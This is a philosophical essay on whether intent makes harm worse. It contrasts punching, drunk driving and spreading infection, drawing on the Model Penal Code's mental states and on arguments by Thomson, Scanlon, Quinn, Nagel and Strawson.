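# Does Intent Matter When Risky Behaviour Harms Others? Punching, Drunk Driving and Spreading Infection

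## The punch, the infection and the four questions they raise

Moral philosophy and law both distinguish hurting someone on purpose from hurting someone by taking a risk. A man who punches a stranger intends the injury. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist usually doesn't, and neither does a woman who goes to work with flu and infects a colleague. All three leave someone worse off. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the difference in intent affects how bad the injury is, how wrong the act is, or only how much blame the person deserves. The answer matters for much ordinary conduct, since nearly everyone has at some point gone out with a cough.

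The COVID-19 pandemic turned this into a public argument. Tom Frieden, a physician who directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2009 to 2017, called for indoor mask mandates in *Former CDC director*, an opinion piece that CNN published on 7 December 2021 as the Omicron variant spread. He argued that the right to swing a fist stops short of another person's nose, and that in the same way "your right to bare your nose and mouth doesn't extend to killing someone" with a deadly virus. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) published an essay objecting to the remark on the grounds that societies knowingly tolerate many deadly risks, such as fast cars.

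The saying about fists and noses began in the campaign against alcohol. O'Toole (2011), in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to the prohibitionist John B. Finch, who told an Iowa City audience in 1882 that a man's right to swing his arm "leaves off where my right not to have my nose struck begins". O'Toole found nothing to support the usual attributions to Oliver Wendell Holmes, John Stuart Mill or Abraham Lincoln. In 1921 a temperance speaker was already linking the saying to infection, moving straight from the fist and the nose to a household with bubonic plague (Dutchess County Historical Society, *Your Liberty My Nose*).

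In some of the early versions, nobody is aiming at a nose. An 1894 telling has a drunk man flinging his hands about on a Baltimore street until one hits a passer-by. A temperance speaker, quoted by a West Virginia newspaper in 1887 in a passage that O'Toole reproduces, said he had no right to throw his arms out in a crowd, "for I might hit somebody on the nose." His point was about risk. People who now compare infecting someone to *punching* them have added an intention that those tellings lacked.

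Frieden (2022), in *Making -- and muddling -- the case for mask and vaccine mandates*, called the fist-and-nose idea a "philosophical underpinning of mandates" and mentioned drunk-driving laws as an example of changing attitudes. But his case for mask mandates depends largely on the odds of harm, since he said it becomes much weaker once a virus is both less lethal and less widespread. By contrast, nobody thinks a punch is more acceptable when punches are rare.

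### Five people and one injury

Frieden's sentence also compares a punch on the nose with a death, which is a far worse injury. To find out what intention contributes, it helps to keep the injury the same and vary only the state of mind. The five people in this example have initials that match their roles: Paul punches, Kate knows, Sam suspects, Nell neglects and Carl is careful.

- Paul punches a stranger in the face because he wants to hurt him.
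- Kate knows that she is infected and very contagious. She spends the evening in a packed bar with no ventilation, expecting that someone there will catch it. She would be glad if nobody did.
- Sam has a sore throat and suspects that he is infected. He goes to the bar anyway and hopes for the best.
- Nell has a sore throat as well, and she knows that the cousin she had lunch with on Sunday has since fallen ill. It never occurs to her that she might be infectious. It would have occurred to a reasonably careful person.
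- Carl has no symptoms and no known contact with anyone ill. He tested himself that morning, and he wears a good mask all evening. The test was wrong and the mask let a little through.

Each of them leaves one stranger with a week of pain, after which the stranger recovers completely.

The example is artificial. A bruised face and a fever feel different, and a virus can spread to a third person, but here both victims suffer the same amount of pain, spend the same number of days in bed and have no lasting damage, and the infection spreads no further. The example also assumes that the pain is the same whether or not the victim thinks somebody meant to cause it, though whether that is true of real people is a question for experiments. Anyone who still finds Paul's act worse than Nell's must therefore explain the difference by something other than the size of the injury.

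The example hides the role of chance because it starts from the injury and works backwards. Paul's punch was almost certain to hurt, whereas Sam might have spent ten such evenings in the same bar without infecting anyone.

### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers can describe these people using the four states of mind listed in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and more than two-thirds of US states have adopted it in whole or in part, according to Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022). Each state of mind is defined in relation to a particular element of an offence. In these cases the relevant element is a result, the stranger's week of pain.

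Paul acts *purposely*, because causing the injury is his "conscious object". This is **intent**, which means acting in order to bring the harm about, either as an end or as a means. If Paul had hit the stranger only to make him let go of a phone, he would still have intended the pain, because he would have been relying on it to make the stranger let go.

Kate acts *knowingly*, which under the Code means she is aware that her conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result. Hers is a **foreseen harm**, one that she expects to cause but does not aim at. Unlike Paul, whose plan fails if his punch misses, Kate has the evening she wanted if everyone in the bar stays healthy.

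The Code sets different bars for knowing that one is infected, which is a present fact, and knowing that one will infect somebody, which is a result. This distinction matters for nearly every real case of infection. A person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe the contrary, but they know a result only if they are practically certain of it. Kate counts as knowing the result only because the example puts her in a packed, airless room and has her expect that someone will fall ill. If she had known she was infected and merely walked through a supermarket, she would have known the fact but only risked the result, like Sam. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the boundary with a hunter who kills a man without wanting him dead. He is reckless if he fires over the man's head at a bird, but he kills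 knowingly if he fires through the man to hit the bird.

Sam acts recklessly because he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". **Recklessness** means being aware of a serious, unjustified risk to others and taking it anyway. The risk may not be substantial if hardly anyone in town is ill and Sam's throat is sore from shouting at a football match. It may be justified if he has gone out to fetch medicine for a child. Under the Code, courts must consider the nature and purpose of the conduct and what the person knew, then decide whether ignoring the risk was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

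Nell acts *negligently*. Sam's thought never occurs to her, and the complaint against her is that it should have. **Negligence** is failing to notice a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed and avoided. The Code's definition is narrower than the everyday one because it again requires a gross deviation, this time from the care a reasonable person would take. A small lapse can therefore count as negligence in ordinary moral talk without being criminal negligence under the Code.

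Carl had none of the Code's four mental states. His case is a **blameless accident**, meaning harm caused by someone who took all reasonable care. Under the Code's general rule, a person who had none of the four mental states is not guilty of an offence. Section 2.05 makes exceptions for minor violations and for offences outside the Code whose legislators plainly meant to impose liability without fault.

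Under section 2.02, proof of a higher mental state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so if a crime requires recklessness, Paul's purpose is enough. When a law doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness. By default, then, Paul can be guilty of a crime, and so can Sam, who noticed the risk, but Nell, who failed to notice it, cannot. Where the Code does grade offences by state of mind, the same result can be a different offence depending on that state. In Antill's example, causing a death is typically murder if purposeful, manslaughter if reckless and negligent homicide if negligent.

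Shen and colleagues ran a series of experiments, using 150 short scenarios, to test whether people without legal training sort and punish conduct as the Code assumes. Even without the Code's definitions, participants reliably told purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart. They did not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct, even with instructions. So lay people distinguish Paul from Nell, and Nell from Carl, without prompting, but they have trouble distinguishing Kate from Sam. This is awkward for arguments about infection, because people who go out while ill often fall somewhere between Kate and Sam.

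The ladder is also not a universally accepted measure of blame. Antill reports that most contemporary moral philosophers and criminal-law theorists instead tie blame to how a person responds to reasons and what that response reveals about the value they put on other people. If they are right, he argues, there should be frequent cases in which someone who acts on purpose is *less* culpable than someone who does the same thing recklessly or negligently. The labels describe a person's state of mind, so ranking them by blame needs a separate argument.

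### What "as bad" can mean

People often ask whether infecting a stranger is as bad as punching him. One person says yes, because the stranger suffers just as much, and another says no, because the person who infected him never meant to. These answers may not contradict each other, since the first is about the victim and the second is about the person who harmed him. "Is it as bad?" combines at least four questions.

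**How badly off is the victim?** This question is about **harm**, a setback to someone's life, health or interests, measured by how much worse off they are than they would otherwise have been. The example is built so that all five strangers are equally badly off. But comparing people with how they would otherwise have been can give surprising results. Suppose the stranger in Kate's bar had been sitting next to another contagious person and would have caught the same illness that night without her. By this measure, Kate has made him little or no worse off, although her virus made him ill. This kind of overlap seldom happens with punches, but it might happen with infections during an epidemic. The example avoids the complication by assuming that each stranger would otherwise have had an ordinary, healthy week.

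**Was the act wrong?** A **wrong** is an act that breaches what one person owes another, whether or not it leaves the other worse off. If Paul punches a boxer in the ring, under the rules, the boxer gets the same sore face but Paul has not wronged him. If Paul swings at a stranger who ducks, the stranger may be unharmed, but on most views Paul has still wronged him.

Paul and Carl are the easiest of the five to judge. Paul has wronged his stranger. Most people would say Carl has wronged nobody, though one could hold that the stranger had a right not to be made ill and that Carl infringed it innocently. Kate, Sam and Nell are harder to judge because, although all three seem to have failed in something they owed the people around them, it is unclear which claim they violated. It may be the same claim Paul violated, a claim not to be injured, or a separate and perhaps lesser claim to have others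 take care. Someone who thinks there is only one claim will be inclined to count Nell's wrong as equal to Paul's and attribute the whole difference between them to blame. Someone who thinks that using a person's pain as an end or a tool is a special offence against that person will count Paul's wrong as worse even before considering blame.

**How much blame is due?** **Blameworthiness**, or culpability, is how much blame a person deserves for an act, given what they aimed at, knew and cared about. The philosopher Peter Strawson, whom Antill quotes, distinguished this from harm by imagining that somebody shoves him. The shover may be pushing him out of danger, trying to injure him, or acting out of contempt and wanting him out of the way. The pain "may be no less acute" from one case to the next, but the resentment it makes sense to feel is very different. Paul is like the shover who wants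 to injure, while Kate and Sam seem more like the one who wants someone out of the way.

Blame can also vary while the wrong stays the same. Suppose Nell missed the obvious because she had been up for three nights with a sick baby. She still did what a careful person would not have done, and the stranger can still complain that she should have thought of it. Yet few would blame her as much as if she had missed it through lack of interest in anyone else. The harm to the stranger is the same in both cases, and arguably so is what she owed him.

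**What may be done about it?** This question has at least three parts, and the five people line up differently for each.

*Compensation* depends first on the loss. If the stranger has a doctor's bill and loses a week's wages, the sum is the same whoever caused it, so there is a case for making Nell pay as much as Paul. Shen and colleagues quote an ancient example from Hammurabi's Code, under which a man who wounds another in a quarrel may swear that he did not do it "wittingly", which bears on his guilt, but must still pay the physicians. Whether Carl should pay too is less clear, since that would move a loss from one innocent person to another.

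*Punishment* depends much more on blame, so the ladder is useful here. Paul is the obvious candidate for punishment, Carl is not a candidate, and Nell's case is contested. The Code's default rule excludes her.

*Prevention* concerns what will happen if nobody steps in, and it can apply to people who have done nothing wrong. Carl's illness makes him just as contagious if he has been careful. If his test had come back positive, it would have made sense to ask him to stay at home, without accusing him of anything. Frieden's 2022 article gives a real example, the compulsory isolation of patients with infectious multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which people generally accept. The danger to others justifies the confinement, even if the patient was neither careless nor malicious.

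Frieden's remark about fists belongs mainly under this last heading. He was arguing for a rule that would cover everyone in a room, including people who were not infected and people who, like Carl, had no reason to think they were. Such a rule can be justified even if nobody it covers is as blameworthy as someone who throws a punch.

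## The view that intent does not change the harm

Intent has little bearing on how badly off the victim is. The strangers Paul and Nell harmed each spend a week in pain. On one view, that is all we need to know to say how much harm each man suffered, since Paul's wish to hurt and Nell's failure to think are facts about Paul and Nell rather than their victims. Some philosophers also argue that intent doesn't generally settle whether an act was wrong, which is a separate claim and harder to defend.

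### Harm without a state of mind

The dominant definitions of harm are comparative, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a university notice of a new paper in which Adam Wingårdh attacks them. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends what he calls the standard account, on which an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Paul's stranger and Nell's stranger each lost the same ordinary week, so on this account the two harms are equal, whatever Paul wanted or Nell overlooked.

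Something can harm a person even if no one caused it. Immerman points out in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* that a tree branch that falls on someone's shoulder harms him, although branches are not agents. Feit (2023), in *Bad Things*, lists beatings, lightning strikes and contagious illnesses together as clear cases of harm. He also endorses the philosopher Ben Bradley's condition that a definition of harm should not presuppose wrongdoing or "vicious intent". A definition that required intent would leave out the harm hurricanes do.

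An example about money makes it hard to believe that intent adds to a harm that is already there. Suppose a billionaire loses a thousand dollars. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, argues that whether a thief took the money affects whether she was wronged, but not whether she was harmed. Similarly, the thief's dishonesty doesn't make her loss greater than a thousand dollars.

Other definitions of harm also leave out the intent of the person who causes it. On one view, a person suffers harm if she ends up worse off than she was before. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose view Rabenberg criticises, thinks of harm as a condition that conflicts badly with the victim's will.

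What the victim *believes* about intent can affect the harm, though. A man who learns that somebody hit him out of hatred may be afraid to walk home for months, and that fear is a harm because it makes his life worse. It would be just as harmful if he were mistaken about the motive. Nell's stranger might be just as frightened if he wrongly believed that she had coughed on him deliberately.

The comparative account has a well-known difficulty with harms that would have happened anyway, like the illness that Kate's stranger would have caught from somebody else. In Feit's example, Bob breaks a man's kneecap, but if he hadn't, Peter would have done the same thing at the same moment. Feit answers that Bob and Peter together harm the man, although neither does so alone. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that this answer has its own problems. The difficulty is the same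 whether Bob broke the kneecap on purpose or by driving clumsily, so it doesn't support the idea that intent changes harm.

In a related case, the attacker's state of mind can affect how much harm he counts as doing. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagined the basketball coach Bobby Knight choking a man who has annoyed him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered the man. If we compare the choking with what Knight would otherwise have done, it was a benefit, and the more vicious the attacker, the less harm he does. Eggleston agrees that this is preposterous. He rejects that comparison and defends the account against Norcross's objections to two other comparisons, in which the attacker does nothing or isn't there at all. Under either of those, Knight's temper doesn't affect how much harm he does.

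### Would the victim care?

A definition can't settle what matters morally. Someone could accept that two injuries are equal as harms and still say that the intended one is morally worse in some other way. Joe Carlsmith proposes a test for such claims in *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* He thinks that if a moral distinction is important in itself, it ought to reflect something the potential victim has reason to care about.

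Carlsmith argues for the test using a different distinction, between doing harm and allowing it. In one version of his case, Maria can save either herself or Wilfred, and it seems she may save herself. In the other, she can save herself only by running Wilfred over, and it seems she may not, even though she will die. Suppose Wilfred doesn't care whether he is killed or left to die. He wants to live, for his family and everything else he loves, but if an avalanche is going to crush him, he would give up nothing to have a bystander fail to rescue him rather than set it off. Now suppose Maria sees Wilfred from a distance and can't tell which version she is in. Her life depends on the answer, so something very important must be at stake. Carlsmith asks to whom it is important, since it isn't important to Wilfred, for whose sake Maria is supposed to die.

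One reply is that Wilfred is wrong about his own interests, as a depressed man is wrong if he thinks it doesn't matter whether he falls out of a window. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. If a friend spent money to ensure that any avalanche that killed Wilfred was one somebody had allowed rather than caused, she wouldn't be helping him, and she might as well give the money to his children.

A better reply is that Wilfred does have something to care about, because killing him would wrong him and letting him die would not. People care about being wronged even when it does them no other harm. Carlsmith answers that this is circular, because the question was *why* killing would wrong Wilfred when letting him die would not. If Wilfred's only reason to care about the difference is that one of the two wrongs him, his caring can't explain why it does. It would be like justifying a club's dress code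 by pointing out that members dislike seeing people break it.

One could stop trying to explain the distinction and say that people simply have a stronger claim against being killed, whether or not they have any reason to care. Carlsmith suspects that most philosophers who accept the distinction hold something like this view. He finds it an alienated picture of morality, in which the rules serve nobody.

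He says much less about intent. In a short passage near the end, he writes that he finds it plausible that people have no reason, of the relevant kind, to care whether they die from intended or merely foreseen harm. He adds that he has thought much less about how the objection generalises. He also does not want to discard the distinctions. He thinks there is a strong practical case for keeping many of the usual norms, and he expects that a theory with several basic duties and no deeper explanation for them will best fit people's lasting intuitions.

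His test may also work less well for intent than for doing and allowing. Suppose somebody offers Kate's stranger a choice between catching her flu and taking an equally painful punch from a man who hates him. Many people would pick the flu. They can mind being hated without first deciding whether hatred wrongs them, so the charge of circularity doesn't obviously apply. A defender of the view can answer that some of this preference is about harm, since a man who hates you may attack you again, and that the rest is about his attitude, which he would have even if he never threw the punch. That seems right, but it shows only that the attitude is a separate thing to mind, not that acting on it adds nothing to what the victim can complain about.

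### Asking whether one may drop the bombs

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, two American moral philosophers, argue that intent doesn't generally settle whether an act is wrong. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot fighting in a just war who is ordered to bomb a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks for advice on whether he may do it.

Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a factory when the bombs will also kill children, and his adviser says it depends on his intention. He may drop the bombs to destroy the factory, foreseeing that the children will die, but not to kill the children and so terrorise the enemy into surrender. Thomson thinks this answer is ridiculous because the adviser is telling the pilot to settle the matter by "looking inward". The pilot needs to know what the bombs will hit, how many people will die, what the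 raid will achieve and whether there is a less terrible way to achieve it, and these facts are the same whichever intention he has. Thomson concludes that the intention with which someone would do a thing is irrelevant to whether he may do it.

This leaves unexplained why most people think that terror bombing is forbidden but that bombing a factory sometimes isn't, even when the same number of civilians die. The traditional explanation, the doctrine of double effect, is that the terror bomber aims at the deaths and the other bomber doesn't. Scanlon gives a different explanation in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, starting from the rules that govern force in war. Armies may use deadly force that would normally be murder, but only against a military objective, with enough care to spare civilians, and with expected civilian deaths in proportion to the objective.

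The factory is a military objective, so a raid on it may be permissible. Civilians are not a military objective, even if killing them would end the war sooner, so a raid aimed only at them has no justification. Suppose a single raid destroys the factory and also kills enough people to break the country's morale. Scanlon says this raid is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone. The damage to morale doesn't help justify the raid, and the raid doesn't become forbidden if its commander privately welcomes that damage. Thomson is less sure there is a difference in principle here. She is drawn to the view that terror bombing, when it is wrong, is wrong because it isn't necessary for any acceptable purpose.

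Scanlon (2008) also explains, in *Moral Dimensions*, why so many people have thought that the aim was decisive. A moral principle can guide a person deciding what to do, and it can also help others judge afterwards how he decided. Scanlon separates these two uses. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Looking back, it is fair to criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break the promise, the answer would have been "because you promised", and his greed would not have come into it. The terror bomber's reasoning is faulty in the same way, and it is easy to mistake that fault for what makes the bombing wrong.

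Intent still matters a good deal on this view because it affects what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act, the significance that a person's reasons for doing it have for him and for other people. Blame depends on this meaning. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of Scanlon's book, Gibbard gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but nobody has to think better of him for it.

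Paul may not hit the stranger because it will hurt the man and nothing justifies hurting him. Kate may not spend the evening in a packed bar for the same kind of reason, because somebody will get ill and an evening out doesn't justify that. If the harm is as great, as likely and as hard to justify, Kate has no more right to go to the bar than Paul has to throw the punch, though he is worse than she is because of what his punch shows about him.

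Scanlon allows exceptions. Intent can change an act's likely consequences, and it can make an act wrong when people are relying on a false impression of that intent. In one of his examples, a man pours out his troubles to a friend who is silently planning to turn them into a comic novel. It would be wrong for the friend to just keep listening, because the man would stop talking if he knew about the plan. But the basic wrong here is taking advantage of a false belief, and intent matters only because the belief is about intent.

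Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, thinks these exceptions don't cover every case. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round. It is true, and you would admit it if asked, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that the aim is part of what kind of act this is, and that "he did it to humiliate her" completely explains why it was wrong. The victim's distress can't replace that explanation, because someone used to such bullying might feel nothing and could still rightly object.

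Lillehammer also disputes one of Scanlon's deeper reasons. Scanlon thinks that only things people can choose between can be permissible or impermissible, and that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason for doing it. Lillehammer replies that this would make sense if wrong acts had to be blameworthy, but Scanlon denies that they do.

The humiliation case seems to me to be a real exception.

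Telling someone an unwelcome truth is humiliating only if it is done in a certain spirit. This doesn't carry over easily to punches and infections, because a broken nose is the same injury whatever the spirit of the punch. It does suggest that a punch thrown to degrade someone in public may be wrong in an additional way, on top of the injury.

### Prevention follows the harm

A person can reject Thomson and Scanlon's view about permission and still draw a practical conclusion from the claim about harm. Eggleston cites John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". If harm is the reason for intervening, a greater harm is a stronger reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

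Suppose a town can afford one of two measures. Extra patrols outside the bars would prevent 20 punches a year, each causing a week of pain, or 140 days in all. Better ventilation inside the bars would prevent 60 careless infections a year, each lasting five days, or 300 days in all. On this view, the town should choose the ventilation, even though the people spreading the infections meant no harm. Likewise, if Nell's virus puts a pensioner in hospital for a month, that infection was a worse event than Paul's punch, and preventing it would have been worth more effort. Carlsmith's point about the avalanche applies here too, since the people in the bar have reason to want fewer days of illness and pain, and little reason to accept more of them so that the harm comes from carelessness instead of intent.

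Intent still matters for prevention because it is evidence of how likely harm is. If Paul misses, he will probably swing again, whereas Kate will be content if nobody catches anything. A police officer who sees a raised fist therefore has better grounds for expecting an injury than one who hears Sam clear his throat. Deliberate violence also frightens people who were never hit, and their fear adds to the total harm. The number of punches is low partly because people already condemn and punish them, so the low number is not a reason to relax the rule.

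### A murder attempt that fails

A man fires a rifle at his neighbour and misses, and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour is no worse off than if the man had never fired, so on the comparative account he has suffered no harm. Yet almost everyone would consider this far more serious than giving someone a cold, which seems to be a problem for the view that harm is what counts.

A defender of the view can reply that it is only about the size of harms. The shot can be wrong even though it missed, like a punch that the stranger ducks, because the bullet was likely to kill when the man fired. Firing through the same window for target practice, knowing that the neighbour was standing there, would have been wrong for the same reason. Preventing such shots still matters, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will miss. If one attempt in four succeeds, stopping four attempts saves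 one life on average.

Some say instead that the risk itself harmed the neighbour. Philosophers dispute this, but the reply doesn't depend on it. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) cites an argument by McCarthy that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when they have harmed nobody.

Thomson has a harder case, in which there was never any danger. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison and plans to give it to her, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that Alfred may give it to his wife, since she needs it to live, and that he will be gravely at fault if he does. Thomson holds that people can be at fault for acts that are not wrong, and that they can also do wrong without being at fault.

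Many readers will find it hard to accept that Alfred acts permissibly. They could say instead that what a person may do depends on what he believes, so Alfred may not give his wife something he believes is poison. But then his belief makes the act wrong, and his aim is still irrelevant. Suppose another husband also believes the stuff is poison, and gives it to his wife to make her sleep through the football, not caring that it will also kill her. He acts wrongly too, though he doesn't aim at her death. Anyone who thinks Alfred still does his wife a worse wrong than this man does must think that aiming at a death counts against an act, apart from the harm and the expectation of harm.

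## The view that an intended injury is a worse wrong

Many people think intending an injury makes an act worse in itself, even if the victim is no worse off. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law* (1881), that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." He was explaining why early English law seems to have let victims of violence sue only for deliberate blows. Suing was a substitute for revenge, and people want revenge when they think somebody has wronged them. Judges later extended liability to harms the defendant had foreseen but not intended, and later still to harms he had not foreseen. In the opening example, Paul would have become liable first, then Kate and then Nell.

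The dog's reaction doesn't prove much about right and wrong. A man who kicks a dog is more likely to hurt it again than a man who trips over it, so the dog would have reason to be warier of him even if it cared only about future pain. People also get angry at objects. Holmes mentions the civilised man who kicks a door when it pinches his finger, and the Athenians, who banished stones and pieces of steel that had killed someone. He also thought that spite should count for little in modern criminal law. In a later lecture he divided intent into foresight of a harm and a desire to bring it about, and concluded that only the foresight mattered, which would put Kate level with Paul.

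Peter Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the example of someone treading on his hand. If the person does it by accident while trying to help him, the pain may be just as sharp as if they had done it in "contemptuous disregard of my existence" or from a malevolent wish to injure him. Strawson says he would still feel a kind and degree of resentment at the contempt or malice that he wouldn't feel at the accident. The example is compatible with the main premise of the opposing view, that intent doesn't change the harm. But if the pain is equal, the extra resentment must be about something else.

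An opponent can accept this and say that resentment is about blame. Scanlon, who denies that intent generally settles what a person may do, can agree that the malicious man deserves more blame. But Strawson also points out that sometimes the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude, as with an insult, deliberate rudeness or studied indifference. If a man spits at a stranger's feet, the stranger has a complaint even though he isn't physically hurt. Strawson adds that people *demand* some degree of goodwill from one another. If they are entitled to it, showing them ill will wrongs them. Paul's stranger would then have two complaints, one about his face and one about the malice.

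### What a punch expresses

The attitude that an act expresses need not be a feeling. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, distinguishes attacks from endangerments in *Criminalizing Endangerment*. An attack is intended to do harm, so it shows "practical hostility" to the victim. A contract killer attacks his victim even if he feels nothing against him. Someone who culpably endangers others shows indifference, because she cares less about their interests than she should.

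This gives Paul's stranger a complaint that Sam's stranger lacks. Sam cared too little about the people around him, but he wasn't against them. Nell's case depends on why she failed to think. Duff says that failing to notice a risk can show a lack of concern for others. That fits Nell if she never thinks about other people, but not if she was worn out by a sick baby. Carl wasn't indifferent to his stranger, though he may have endangered him, since on Duff's definition a person can endanger someone without being at fault.

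### Using people

An older explanation concerns the part that a harm plays in someone's plans. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided he doesn't intend the death. Later Catholic writers developed the idea into the **doctrine of double effect**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four traditional conditions under which someone may do a thing that has a bad effect:

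- The act is good or neutral in itself.
- The person does not will the bad effect.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
- The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

A secular version can be less strict, holding only that causing a harm as a means needs a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect.

Neither version excuses everyone who meant no harm. Kate fails the fourth condition, because an evening out isn't worth a stranger's week of illness. The doctrine matters most when people have a good reason for acting, as the bombers in a just war do.

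Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, gave an influential account of why harm as a means should be harder to justify. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends the doctrine on the grounds that such acts involve an offensive "presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". He calls it *direct agency* when someone deliberately involves people in something because involving them serves his purpose, and they come to harm as a result. He calls other harmful conduct *indirect*. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be under his bombs, whereas the pilot attacking the factory would achieve his aim just as well if the town were empty.

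Quinn holds that people have rights over their own lives, bodies and freedom. If someone can be useful to a project only at the cost of one of these, he should serve it "only voluntarily", a phrase quoted in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993). Paul's stranger never volunteered to be hit. This is also true if Paul hits him only to make him let go of a phone, since Paul is then using the man's body to get what he wants. Sam, Nell and Carl did not use the strangers they infected, since they would all have had the evening they wanted if those strangers had stayed at home.

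Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that someone can do a permissible act for the very reasons that Quinn finds offensive, so if those reasons made acts wrong, they would make too many acts wrong. Suppose Carl thinks everyone else in the bar is there for his amusement. That is an ugly way to think of people, but he has still tested himself and put on a mask, and it is hard to believe that he must go home. Quinn's explanation works better if the offence lies in what the agent does to someone, such as hitting him to make him open his hand, than if it lies in how the agent thinks of people while acting.

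FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, similarly defends the doctrine by distinguishing types of act from particular acts. He is responding to critics such as Thomson, who object that the doctrine makes whether an act is permissible depend on the character of the person who does it.

### Following the harm

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that aiming at a result differs from knowingly producing it because a person who aims at something lets it guide what he does, and adjusts his conduct if he seems likely to fail. In his example, a man twists a child's arm because hurting the child will help him rescue his injured friends. The child cries out as a plea to stop, but the man takes the cry as a sign that the plan is working. If the child felt nothing, the man would use more force or switch arms. Nagel argues that pain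 ought to repel us, so a person who aims at it is guided at every step towards something he should be moving away from.

Paul also adjusts to whatever the stranger does to protect himself. If the stranger steps back, Paul steps forward, and if he raises his hands, Paul aims lower. Carlsmith asked what the victim has reason to care about. One possible answer is whether somebody is working against his efforts to stay unhurt, though part of the reason to care is that this makes him more likely to get hurt.

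*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) includes a case without that extra likelihood. As it starts to rain, a man asks his rich uncle to go out and roll up the car windows. The chance that lightning will strike the uncle is one in a million, but it does. The second version is the same, except that the man sends his uncle out *hoping* for the lightning, because he wants his inheritance. McMahan thinks this difference in intention transforms the morality of the act. Someone who agrees with Thomson will say that the nephew may ask for the windows to be shut in both versions, and is merely a horrible man in the second. Nagel's explanation supports McMahan. If the rain had stopped, the hopeful nephew would have looked for another errand, so he wasn't simply asking for the windows to be shut. But an errand on the porch, for example, would not have put the uncle in any more danger,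 and anyone who thinks that only harm and risk count will see just a bad character in the case.

Nagel has doubts about his own account. The man who twists the child's arm is trying to save his friends, so one could say that the overall good guides him and the pain is only a means to it. Nagel replies that, from the man's own point of view, he is still immediately trying to produce pain, but admits that this may look unimportant from outside. He thinks the conflict between the two points of view has no natural resolution. Paul can't use this defence because he has no larger good in mind, so Nagel's explanation is more secure for an ordinary punch than for the hard cases he designed it for.

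### Where Kate stands

Kate expects to infect somebody but isn't trying to. On each explanation, her wrong falls somewhere between Paul's and Carl's, though how close it is to Paul's varies.

Kate is closest to Paul if the extra wrong lies in contempt. Strawson discusses excuses that soften resentment, such as "He didn't mean to" and "He didn't know", which work by showing that the injury is consistent with the regard we demand of one another. Carl can offer both. Kate can say that she didn't mean to infect anyone, but not that she didn't know she might, and giving a stranger a week of illness for an evening out shows a lack of proper regard for him. In the trodden-hand example, Strawson groups contemptuous disregard with the wish to injure and contrasts both with the accident. Kate would be glad if nobody fell ill, so her disregard isn't total, but judging by that example, her stranger has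 little reason to resent her much less than Paul's stranger resents him.

On Quinn's explanation, it depends on whom she infects. If she infects a man at the next table, she hasn't used him. But suppose she spends two hours talking to someone because she enjoys his company, and he catches the flu from her. She involved him in a conversation she wanted, and it made him ill. This seems to be direct agency as Quinn defines it, because the harm itself need not be useful or intended. Quinn also requires that the act would violate one of the victim's rights whatever its intention, but the man she talked to plausibly had a right to a warning.

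Fischer and colleagues found a similarly odd result. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse, knowing that drunk drivers are racing nearby and will kill him. Sam's death is of no use to Jack, but Quinn has to classify the case with the terror bomber. McMahan proposes a narrower definition, on which, roughly, an act counts as direct agency only if the person intends an effect on the victim that is harmful in itself or that she believes is enough to cause serious harm or make it highly probable. On this definition, the Sam from the opening example does not exercise direct agency even if he chats to his stranger all night, since he only suspects that he is ill. Kate does, if she thinks the man she is talking to will probably catch a serious illness. Perhaps this is right, since drawing someone into a conversation that will make him ill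 does seem worse than sitting across the room from him.

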